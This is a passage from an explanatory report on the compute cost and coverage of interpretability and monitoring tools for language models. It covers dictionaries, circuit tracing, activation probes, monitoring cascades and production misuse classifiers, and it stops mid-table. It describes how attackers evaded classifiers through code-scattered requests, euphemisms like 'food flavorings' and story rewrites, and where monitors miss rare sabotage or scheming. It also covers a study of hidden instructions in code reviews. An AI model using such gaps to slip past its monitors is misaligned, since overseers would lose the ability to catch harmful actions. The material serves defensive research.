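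The estimate leaves out failed runs and the search for good training settings, and it counts only one dictionary per layer. As Zhang and colleagues explain, researchers can also fit separate dictionaries to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, and adding both would triple the compute. But an audit may not need every layer. A dictionary of a million latents on a single layer would take about 0.02% of the model's training compute, roughly as much as collecting the activations.

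Larger models change the sums in two opposite ways. In a standard design N is about 12d²L, and substituting this into the two formulas gives:

dictionary cost ÷ model training cost ≈ (n × dictionary tokens) ÷ (6d × training tokens)

Since d grows with the model, a dictionary of fixed size takes less compute relative to the model. But Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same accuracy, and that their accuracy improved more slowly as they grew.

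### How much a larger dictionary buys

The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained in 2024 had 16 million latents and covered one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, in passages of only 64 tokens each. They had to split it into 512 parts to run it, and they lacked the compute to train it until it stopped improving.

From a series of smaller runs they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error from the compute. The error here is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to capture:

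share missed ≈ 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used for the dictionary as a fraction of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The exponent is so small that ten times the compute lowers the second term by only 18%, and halving that term would take nearly 4,000 times the compute. The first term is a constant 9%, which Gao and colleagues suggest could be noise or structure that this kind of dictionary cannot express.

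They caution against reading too much into this error, because a larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately without its latents being more useful. In a test that is easier to interpret, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The drop in prediction score may be modest, since the last 90% of training compute brings small gains, but some of a model's most advanced abilities may depend on those gains.

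Some of the compute is also wasted on "dead" latents, which stop activating on any text and become more common as a dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their techniques cut this to 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features probably refers to this dictionary. If so, and if the model holds a billion concepts as he guesses, Anthropic had found closer to 1% of them than 3%.

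Training a billion latents in total would take much less compute than training a billion per layer. Spread over the example model's 62 layers, they come to about 16 million per layer, the size of the dictionary OpenAI trained for GPT-4. Training them on 8 billion tokens would take 23% of the model's training compute. With the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used, it would take 1.1 times the model's training compute, or 19% of it with ideal sparse computation. A rich developer could afford that much compute for an important model, though probably not for every version it releases.

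For a billion latents per layer, the table's figure of 14 times the model's training compute is almost certainly too low. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a GPT-4 dictionary needs before it stops improving grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A thousand times as many latents would then need about 90 times as many tokens. If 8 billion tokens are enough for a million latents per layer, training a billion per layer properly would take around 1,250 times the model's training compute. The exact number is unreliable because it extends the trend far beyond the data. But a billion latents would probably still need many more tokens than a million. If 32 latents are active on each token, 8 billion tokens would activate each of a billion latents only 256 times on average, and the rarer ones far less often.

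The number of latents may also be a poor guide to the number of concepts. An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. In Mistral-7B, a small open model, the activations for the twelve months form a ring. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that an ordinary SAE tends to use many latents for such a shape, each representing one part of it.

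They prove a lower bound on how many it needs. Suppose a concept fills m dimensions and the dictionary may use only k latents at a time to describe it, with k smaller than m. The number of latents must then grow at least as fast as:

(1 ÷ error)^((m − k)/k)

If a dictionary represents a five-dimensional concept using one latent at a time, halving the error multiplies this bound by 16, but five latents are enough if the dictionary can use them all at once. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore replace single latents with small groups that share a concept. In their Mistral experiment, they selected 77 ordinary latents that responded to month names, and the 12 most important supplied 28% of the activity. With their method, two of the eight groups supplied 67%.

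The improvement reduced reconstruction accuracy somewhat, and they tried the method only on Mistral-7B and the even smaller GPT-2. Still, a model whose structure takes a billion latents to capture may have far fewer than a billion concepts, and better dictionaries could be smaller. Some researchers argue that a model's neurons can be interpreted without any dictionary, which would avoid most of this computation.

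### Storing the activations

In the example, each token produces 5,376 numbers at each of 62 layers. At two bytes per number, 8 billion tokens produce about 5.3 petabytes. A developer can avoid storing this data by training the dictionaries while the model runs, but then has to rerun the model for each new dictionary. Rerunning it takes comparatively little compute, so the storage requirement is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

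Developers can also store fewer activations and reuse them. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They kept the total amount of dictionary training the same and varied only the number of distinct activations. Accuracy rose quickly as they added activations, then levelled off. With 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion tokens of training, reusing 20 to 40 million stored activations worked nearly as well as using fresh ones throughout, and took 32 to 64 times less storage.

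The saving shrank for larger dictionaries. With 128,000 latents, the store had to hold 160 to 320 million activations, and storage fell only four- to eightfold. The required store grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents, and if that continued, a million latents would need 1.3 to 2.6 billion activations per layer. The example's 5.3 petabytes would then fall to between 0.9 and 1.7 petabytes. The compute for training the dictionaries would stay the same, because the autoencoder would still process 8 billion activations, counting repeats.

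For safety work, the method has a drawback that average accuracy hardly registers. Repeating a set of activations can't teach the dictionary about a feature that never occurs in it. Koriagin and colleagues give the chance of missing a feature as:

(1 − p)^U

Here p is how often the feature occurs and U is the number of different activations, which the formula treats as independent. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, a store of 20 million activations would miss it 82% of the time, and a store of 320 million would miss it 4% of the time. A model's plans for sabotage might be that rare in ordinary text. The developer could add text in which models scheme or cheat, but that helps only with problems the developer has already thought of.

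### Labelling the latents

Labelling used to be a serious obstacle because no team of people can read examples for millions of features. Language models now do most of the labelling. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

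Most of the saving came from a cheaper way to check the labels. In the older method, a model had to predict, from the label alone, how strongly a latent would activate on every token of a passage. EleutherAI had a model judge only whether whole passages, or highlighted words within them, matched the label. This cut the text in each request from about 24,000 tokens to fewer than 800.

At those prices, labelling a map of moderate size is affordable. The smaller map's 62 million latents would cost between $54,000 and $350,000 to label, and the larger map's 62 billion would cost between $54 million and $350 million. These are 2024 prices, so the same work should cost less now.

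However, labels that take little compute to produce are often imprecise. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" is far too broad for this feature, but it scores well under the older method. They found that measuring such false matches properly takes an extremely large amount of compute, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

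EleutherAI tried a stricter test, in which a model had to write new sentences that would activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate it. Some latents also have no recognisable trigger. One responded to a jumble of function words and punctuation, and the labelling model could explain it only from the words it promoted, such as "she" and "her". A developer who wants reliable labels will probably have to pay considerably more than the basic price.

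### Working out the circuits

A labelled dictionary lists a model's parts, but people still have to work out how those parts interact, and their time may be harder to get than compute. Lindsey and colleagues found that a quarter of their attribution graphs gave a satisfying explanation. If a researcher needs two hours to study each graph, explaining 1,000 prompts would take 4,000 attempts and 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. A popular model answers that many prompts almost instantly. Patel and colleagues already use a language model to group features, and automated research may reduce the human share of the work much further.

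A more basic question is whether any program could find circuits efficiently. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this question for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that resemble a language model's feed-forward steps. They call a set of neurons a "sufficient" circuit for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. The whole network always qualifies, so researchers want a small circuit, and the problem is to decide whether the network contains a sufficient one of at most u neurons.

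Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a generally fast way to find them. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns a well-known puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find, say, four people in a crowd who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, an input neuron and an output neuron. A pair's neuron activates only if both people's neurons do, and the output neuron activates only if at least six pair neurons do. Four people who all know one another form six pairs, so the network has a sufficient circuit of twelve neurons (the input, four people, six pairs and the output) only if four such people exist.

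The same construction works for a group of any size, so a method that always found the smallest circuit quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly. Nobody knows how to solve the puzzle quickly for large groups.

The network in this proof has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow models. Adolfi and colleagues show that several standard kinds of approximation are also hard, so accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest would not remove the difficulty. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input, instead of one, is probably harder still.

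Some of the problems they studied are easy. One is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it needs. A program can do this by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion still works, and the last neuron deleted is one it needs. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but the search runs the network at most once per neuron. Another easy task is finding neurons that activate on every example of a concept and on none of a set of counterexamples. Testing whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of neurons from a chosen set is also manageable if the set is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million combinations.

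The hardness results concern the worst case, a network that someone could design to be as hard to analyse as possible, so they don't rule out analysing trained networks, which might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that they are easier, because existing search methods often find different circuits from one another, or circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. But engineers solve many large NP-complete problems with software that works well on typical cases, and the one-input version of the circuit problem can be translated into a form that such software can take as input.

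Oversight may not need the smallest circuit. Circuit tracing avoids the hard search for it by dropping weak links. The resulting graph is not guaranteed to be minimal or complete, but the Dallas graph held up when researchers tested it on the model. Guarantees would still be useful, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery that provides them.

The hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. The main results assume that P ≠ NP, and those about shallow networks and small circuits assume a further conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Adolfi and colleagues do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption behind many other hardness results in computer science.

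### Building models that are easier to read

All this work is needed because developers train a model first and try to understand it afterwards. They could instead train it so that its parts stay separate. OpenAI did this with its weight-sparse transformers in November 2025, setting most of the connections between neurons to zero, which left compact circuits that researchers can inspect.

In the later *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, but the model sets all but the eight strongest to zero on each token, so each neuron has to specialise.

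To measure how readable the neurons were, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most. It then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, it was right 61% of the time.

The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". Fourteen of 15 further prompts reached the same standard with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. This fits the complexity results fairly well, because with eight neurons active per token in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt has only about 400 candidates, and a simple search has a good chance of finding a small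 circuit among them.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test dictionaries, because its true parts are known. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with the right number of latents and the right number active. They compared each true neuron's direction with the closest one in the dictionary, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The SAE averaged 0.47 and the transcoder 0.71. A developer could therefore spend the compute to train a dictionary of the right size and still get many of the features wrong, though a transcoder seems to recover them more accurately for similar compute.

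The sparse, readable model also needs more computation than the ordinary model with the same accuracy, which had 1,024 feed-forward neurons per layer, an eighth as many. The sparse model must score all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, so its feed-forward steps need about four times as much arithmetic, even if it skips all further work on the other neurons. Within the range they tested, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same accuracy. They suggest this means larger interpretable models may be practical, and point out that existing designs already widen their layers without a matching rise in compute.

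Nobody knows whether the trend holds for a model trained on more than children's stories. A developer builds a dictionary only once per model, which for the smaller map takes 1.4% of the training compute, but a less efficient design needs extra compute throughout training and for every token the model processes in use. Unless that extra compute becomes very small, developers have more reason to use such designs for research models than for their main products.

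## The cost of monitoring a model in use

A developer maps a model once but monitors it for as long as people use it, so the compute needed for monitoring grows with every token the model handles. In the 27-billion-parameter example, making the smaller map took 1.4% of the model's training compute. A monitor as large as the model that processes all the model's input and output would use more compute than that after about 590 billion tokens.

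Monitoring also has to be fast. Users have to wait if a chatbot's reply is held until the monitor has checked it. Without that delay, the monitor may raise an alarm only after the model has given out dangerous instructions or, if it is an agent, deleted files.

### Probes

A linear probe on one layer of the example model takes about 11,000 operations per token, two for each of the activation's 5,376 numbers. The model takes 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly one part in five million. The probe needs so few operations because the model has already computed the activations. A probe that uses all 62 layers still takes only about 670,000 operations, or one part in 80,000.

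Most of the cost of a probe comes from other sources, including the labelled data used to train it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe flags requests for help with cyberattacks and the model's compliance with them. The company trained it on more than a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations. About half of the conversations came from real use, and an automated attacker produced a third. A language model labelled each passage by answering a series of questions about the company's policy, which took several calls per passage. The developer pays for this labelling once, and the probe then imitates the language model's judgements on live traffic. Accuracy was still improving at a million passages, so a developer who wants a better probe probably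 has to pay for more labels.

Engineers also have to get the activations out of a system built to produce text quickly. A large model runs across several chips, each doing part of the calculation. In *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it captured activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, on eight chips. It copied the activations at points where the chips had already merged their results, so it did not have to reassemble the pieces.

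A probe works only on the model it was made for, so each new model requires collecting new activations and training a new probe. A new policy also requires new labels. Only whoever runs the model can access its activations, so a business that rents a model through the developer's interface can't add its own probe.

Alfano and colleagues measured how much their probe slows down the model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it takes around 700,000 operations per token, against 46 billion for Beam. The slowdown was far greater than those counts suggest in both setups they tested. With Beam running on four chips for 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared one of those chips reduced output by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Moving the probe to a fifth chip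 reduced the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware, so output per chip fell by about a fifth. Sharing a chip was therefore more efficient, unless one scoring chip can serve several copies of the model.

### Tools that give more detail

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is among the most compute-intensive monitoring methods. Its verbalizer is as large as the monitored model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one token takes about 500 times the compute the model used to process it. Describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 50 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for even a single transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, and they rule out running an NLA on every token of a production training run. They think probes and sparse autoencoders might scale that far.

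Sampling makes an NLA practical on long transcripts, though it can miss whatever happens between the sampled tokens. Describing 50 positions takes 25,000 tokens, which adds 25% to the compute for a 100,000-token transcript. Describing 50 positions in a 1,000-token chat would take 25 times as much compute as the chat itself.

For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the share of variation captured from 38% to 71%. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, this stage would cost about $1,700. It used at most about 0.09% of the example model's training compute, a figure that assumes the chips ran at their top theoretical speed. These estimates cover one layer and exclude the warm start and any failed runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole process, which trains two full-sized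 models together, may be prohibitive at the frontier. A developer may not need a new NLA for every version of a model, because their NLAs seemed to keep working on differently fine-tuned versions, though the researchers did not study this carefully.

Other tools fall between these extremes. The table estimates how much compute each would need on the example model, for one activation at one layer unless otherwise noted.

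| Tool | Operations | Compared with the model's own work on a token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 11,000 | 1/5,000,000 |
| Linear probe on all 62 layers | 670,000 | 1/80,000 |
| Jacobian lens, scoring 262,000 words | 2.9 billion | 1/19 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a million latents | 11 billion | 1/5 |
| Activation oracle, 50 tokens of question and answer | 2.7 trillion | 50 times |
| NLA, 500 tokens of description | 27 trillion | 500 times |

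The Jacobian lens takes little compute to run because researchers do the demanding computation beforehand. For each layer, they measure how small changes in an activation affect what the model computes later, and average the results over many tokens into one table of numbers. To use the lens, they multiply an activation by its layer's table and then score every word in the vocabulary. The scoring takes nearly all of the 2.9 billion operations.

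A developer interested in only a few words, such as "manipulation", could combine the two steps in advance into one direction per word. Checking for each word would then take about as many operations as running a linear probe. Each direction would act as a probe that needs no labelled data, though it would probably be less accurate than a trained one.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved lens. They sort the activations into groups, measure each group separately and learn weights that mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The new lens was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It still uses one table per layer, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

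An activation oracle takes less compute to run than an NLA if the question and answer are short. Training one can also take less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a simpler method, teaching the oracle to reproduce the text before an activation, often worked as well as starting from an NLA. But rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%, and an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA avoids the second problem because it isn't given a question.

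### Cascades

A developer doesn't have to choose one of these tools for all its traffic. In a cascade, a cheap probe screens everything and a costlier reader checks only what the probe flags:

average cost = cost of the probe + (share flagged × cost of the reader)

The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check. Each additional stage adds an average amount of compute per query equal to the compute it uses when run, multiplied by the share of traffic that reaches it.

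Suppose the example model handles conversations of 2,000 tokens. A probe scores all of them and sends 5.5% to a text classifier with 4 billion parameters, which needs about 8 billion operations per token. The most worrying 0.1% of all conversations then go to an NLA that describes 50 activations in each. The figures below are percentages of the compute needed to run the model.

| Stage | Conversations checked | Cost for each one checked | Average over all conversations |
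|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| Text classifier | 5.5% | 15% | 0.8% |
| NLA, 50 activations | 0.1% | 1,250% | 1.25% |

The total is about 2.1% of the model's compute. Running the text classifier on everything would take 15%, and running the NLA on 50 activations from every conversation would take 12.5 times as much compute as the model. The NLA is the most compute-intensive tool, but it is practical if it runs on only about one conversation in a thousand.

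A cascade's weakness is that the reader never checks conversations the probe doesn't flag. If the probe flags 95% of harmful conversations and the reader recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches about 86%. An NLA that reads only what a probe flags also loses most of its main advantage, which is the chance that it will mention something nobody thought to look for. A developer could recover some of that advantage by also sending the NLA a random 0.1% of conversations, which would take a further 1.25% in compute.

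### Systems in production

Anthropic built a cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its previous system used one text classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through computer code, or by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the replacement. A single classifier that read each reply together with the request was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the old system. A cascade of two text classifiers reduced this to 28% of the old system's compute, and using a probe as the first stage reduced it to 3.5%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

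The probe uses activations from every layer, since using fewer layers let more attacks through. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the text as it is generated. A harmful exchange may begin with an innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger an alarm.

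The system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, with its decisions recorded but not applied. The probe flagged 5.5% of the traffic and sent it to a text classifier. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged exchanges.

The probe clearly saved compute, but its effect on robustness is less certain. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, the lowest rate of any system they tested. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, they would have found only 1.7 on average in the same number of attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. There is little sign that the probe made the system weaker.

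Google DeepMind tested probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests, and Google used the results when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared the probes with Gemini models that read the prompt and gave a verdict. The table shows error rates for Flash when it reads the prompt, a simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, and the probe they selected.

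| | Flash reading the text | Averaging probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

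The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training on long prompts can fix this, but it was 22 times more expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so training it requires only short prompts.

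The selected probe had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This error figure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which suits a product with mostly innocent users. But it makes the probe's misses look less serious than they are, since the probe let through about twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash.

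A cascade that combines the probe with Flash does better than either alone. When the probe passed the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Flash and classified the rest, the error was lower than Flash's. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though their margins of error are wide.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more demanding system. Since August 2026, the company has monitored its models for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards during training, testing and tool use. Classifiers score the activations at every token the model writes and pass suspicious cases to a series of AI investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

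OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. That is far more than Anthropic's 1%, and the difference probably comes from the investigators, because scoring activations takes so little compute. The cascade formula gives a total of 20% if, for example, 4% of the activity goes to investigators that each use five times the compute of what they examine. OpenAI evidently considers this justified for models that could do serious damage, but few companies would accept it for an ordinary chatbot.

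The system is also slower than a filter on a chatbot. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a serious security breach, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could keep working for an hour after the detection.

The timing of the first alert varies even when a probe scores every token. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the first alert came before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865 of 2,828 harmful conversations. It came later in 795, and 168 produced no alert. They also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's turn. The probe was not running when the attacker devised these attacks, so the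 attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

### Reading only the text

Instead of using activations, a developer could have a small language model read the conversation. This works with any model, including someone else's, and the developer can change the policy by editing a prompt. If the small model caught as much as probes do, there would be little reason to build probes.

In Alfano and colleagues' headline result, a probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model, caught 72.7% by reading the text. They had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a trial set. But the probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. When the task was only to say whether a conversation contained anything harmful, the results were close, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

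On single requests, the monitors that read the text did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. The probe also raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole.

The probe also had a large advantage unrelated to activations, because it had trained on a million examples while the text readers had only a written policy to follow. Cunningham and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training their probe and their text classifiers on similar data. Their probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than one about a third of that size. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding, from 2025, that linear probes matched a text classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored.

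Probes and text classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a probe and a text classifier stopped more attacks and took less compute than averaging the scores of two text classifiers.

A deeper form of the objection is that activations contain little information that the text doesn't. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* In one task, a model judged whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong, while the user hinted at an answer. A monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the model's verdict. In the other task, the model reviewed a proposed code change that contained a hidden instruction to accept it.

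Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors that used the model's internal states from the original conversation with monitors that used only the states produced when the same model reread the conversation in an altered form. The altered conversation was paraphrased, copied into a single message, or preceded by a note that it was a replay. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a conversation in which the model had given in above one in which it had not, so guessing would score 0.5. For Qwen3-32B on the forum task, monitors scored 0.97 with the original states, 0.96 with the single message and 0.90 with the paraphrase. Across all the experiments, monitors using the original states beat the best alternative by at most 0.014.

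Most of the information these monitors needed could be recovered from the transcript, which seriously weakens the idea that activations preserve a record of what the model did that the transcript lacks. The original activations mattered more in conversations where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that they are most useful when a decision depends on small details.

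But the result hardly affects the argument about computation. The same model had to reread the whole transcript to recover the information, and that takes about five million times as many operations as a linear probe. A probe can therefore be worth having even if it detects nothing that a careful reader of the text would miss.

Monitoring in this experiment was also easy in one respect, because the models answered with a single token and no written reasoning. When a model such as GPT-6 Astra solves a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, a small text classifier would have to solve the problem itself to follow, whereas a probe could use the activations in which the model had already solved it.

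## How much of a model the tools cover

The third premise is that the tools cover enough of the model to make a serious problem unlikely in the part nobody has examined. Researchers often express coverage as a percentage, but they use "coverage" to mean at least four different quantities, and a tool can score high on one and close to zero on another.

### Four kinds of coverage

For natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers report the share of variation captured, which measures how accurately a tool can rebuild activations. Concept coverage is the share of the model's concepts that the tool can identify. Computation coverage is the share of the steps between input and output that an explanation accounts for. Input coverage is the share of the model's conversations, or of the tokens in them, on which anyone has run the tool.

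Variation and input coverage are easy to calculate. It is harder to calculate how many of a large model's concepts or computations the tools cover, because nobody has a complete list of either to compare the results with.

| Tool | Variation captured | Concepts | Computations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on live traffic | Almost none | One | None | All |
| SAE on one layer | Most | Many, out of an unknown total | None | All, if the developer can afford it |
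| Attribution graph | Part, with error nodes for the rest | Those active on one prompt | The main steps, on some prompts | One prompt |
| NLA on 50 tokens | 60 to 80% at one layer | No fixed list | None | 50 per transcript |

A dictionary can account for almost all the variation in a model's activations and still miss a concept. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variation in the activation when it does. It supplies about a millionth of the total variation, so a dictionary could miss it completely and still score 99.9999%.

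A tool that captures less variation can also be more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions from NLAs for three Claude models contained information that the activations should hold. The NLA for Opus 4.6 captured the smallest share of variation throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The three models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

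Researchers can measure concept coverage on artificial data because they put the concepts there themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment with 128 known features. A common type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 latents at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Allowing more latents at a time normally makes the reconstruction more accurate, so a developer who chose this setting by reconstruction accuracy alone could end up with a dictionary that found far fewer of the true features.

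### What the reconstructions and graphs leave out

In OpenAI's 2024 test, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute when one layer's activations were replaced with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the best SAEs usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. Those estimates are for a single SAE at a single layer. Studying circuits requires several at once, which could reduce performance further.

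Bushnaq thought that few people outside the field realised this, partly because papers usually reported the damage as a rise in loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, on a linear scale. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model passes through the high values early in training and needs far more compute for each later improvement. An SAE might therefore capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

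These are old figures, and newer dictionaries may lose less. Circuit tracing also avoids the problem in one sense, because its error nodes put back whatever the features fail to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the same precaution for anyone who edits a feature:

edited activation = original activation + change in the chosen features

Keeping the part of the activation that the dictionary missed lets researchers measure the effect of an edit without the damage from the reconstruction. But some of the model's computation still depends on that part, which nobody has explained.

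Circuit tracing succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers tried in March 2025. That figure is a share of prompts, though it is sometimes taken for the share of the model's computation that they understood. Even a satisfying graph shows only the main steps behind one output. The success rate might also be lower on ordinary traffic, since researchers tend to pick short prompts that they have some hope of understanding.

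### Why simple probes often beat SAEs

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. In *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, called for less research that assumes SAEs work well and more into why they lose to "dumb baselines like linear probes". He did not conclude that the field should abandon them. By December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, towards problems on which it could measure progress, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

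Probes and SAEs cover a model in different ways, which helps explain the result. A probe uses the whole activation, including the part that an SAE fails to rebuild, and is trained on labelled examples of the one property that matters. An SAE is trained without a target property, so it may spread the property over many latents, or a more specific latent may take it over, which researchers call absorption. For example, a latent for state capitals might stay inactive on "Austin" because the latent for Austin already carries that information. An auditor who saw the inactive latent could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing a capital.

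Lamsiyah and colleagues found similar results for controlling a model. In one benchmark, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards answering in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one calculated from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Some studies that favour SAEs compared an SAE classifier with a baseline that used only the last token's activation. A baseline that combined the activations from all the tokens reduced the SAE's advantage.

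They advise starting with a well-made probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable vocabulary would help people discover things they had not thought to look for. This is reasonable, but discovery is also where an audit most needs good concept coverage. A large vocabulary was not enough in the 2026 auditing game, where the SAE revealed individual habits but never the motive that connected them.

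### What fifty tokens can miss

An NLA needs so much compute that auditors run it on a sample of tokens. If a sign of trouble appears on a share p of the tokens, and an auditor picks n tokens at random, the chance of missing every instance is:

(1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the 50 tokens that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled from each transcript. It also shows how many samples are needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one instance, and how much text an NLA would write at 500 tokens per description.

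| Tokens showing the sign | Chance that 50 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance | Text the NLA writes |
|---|---|---|---|
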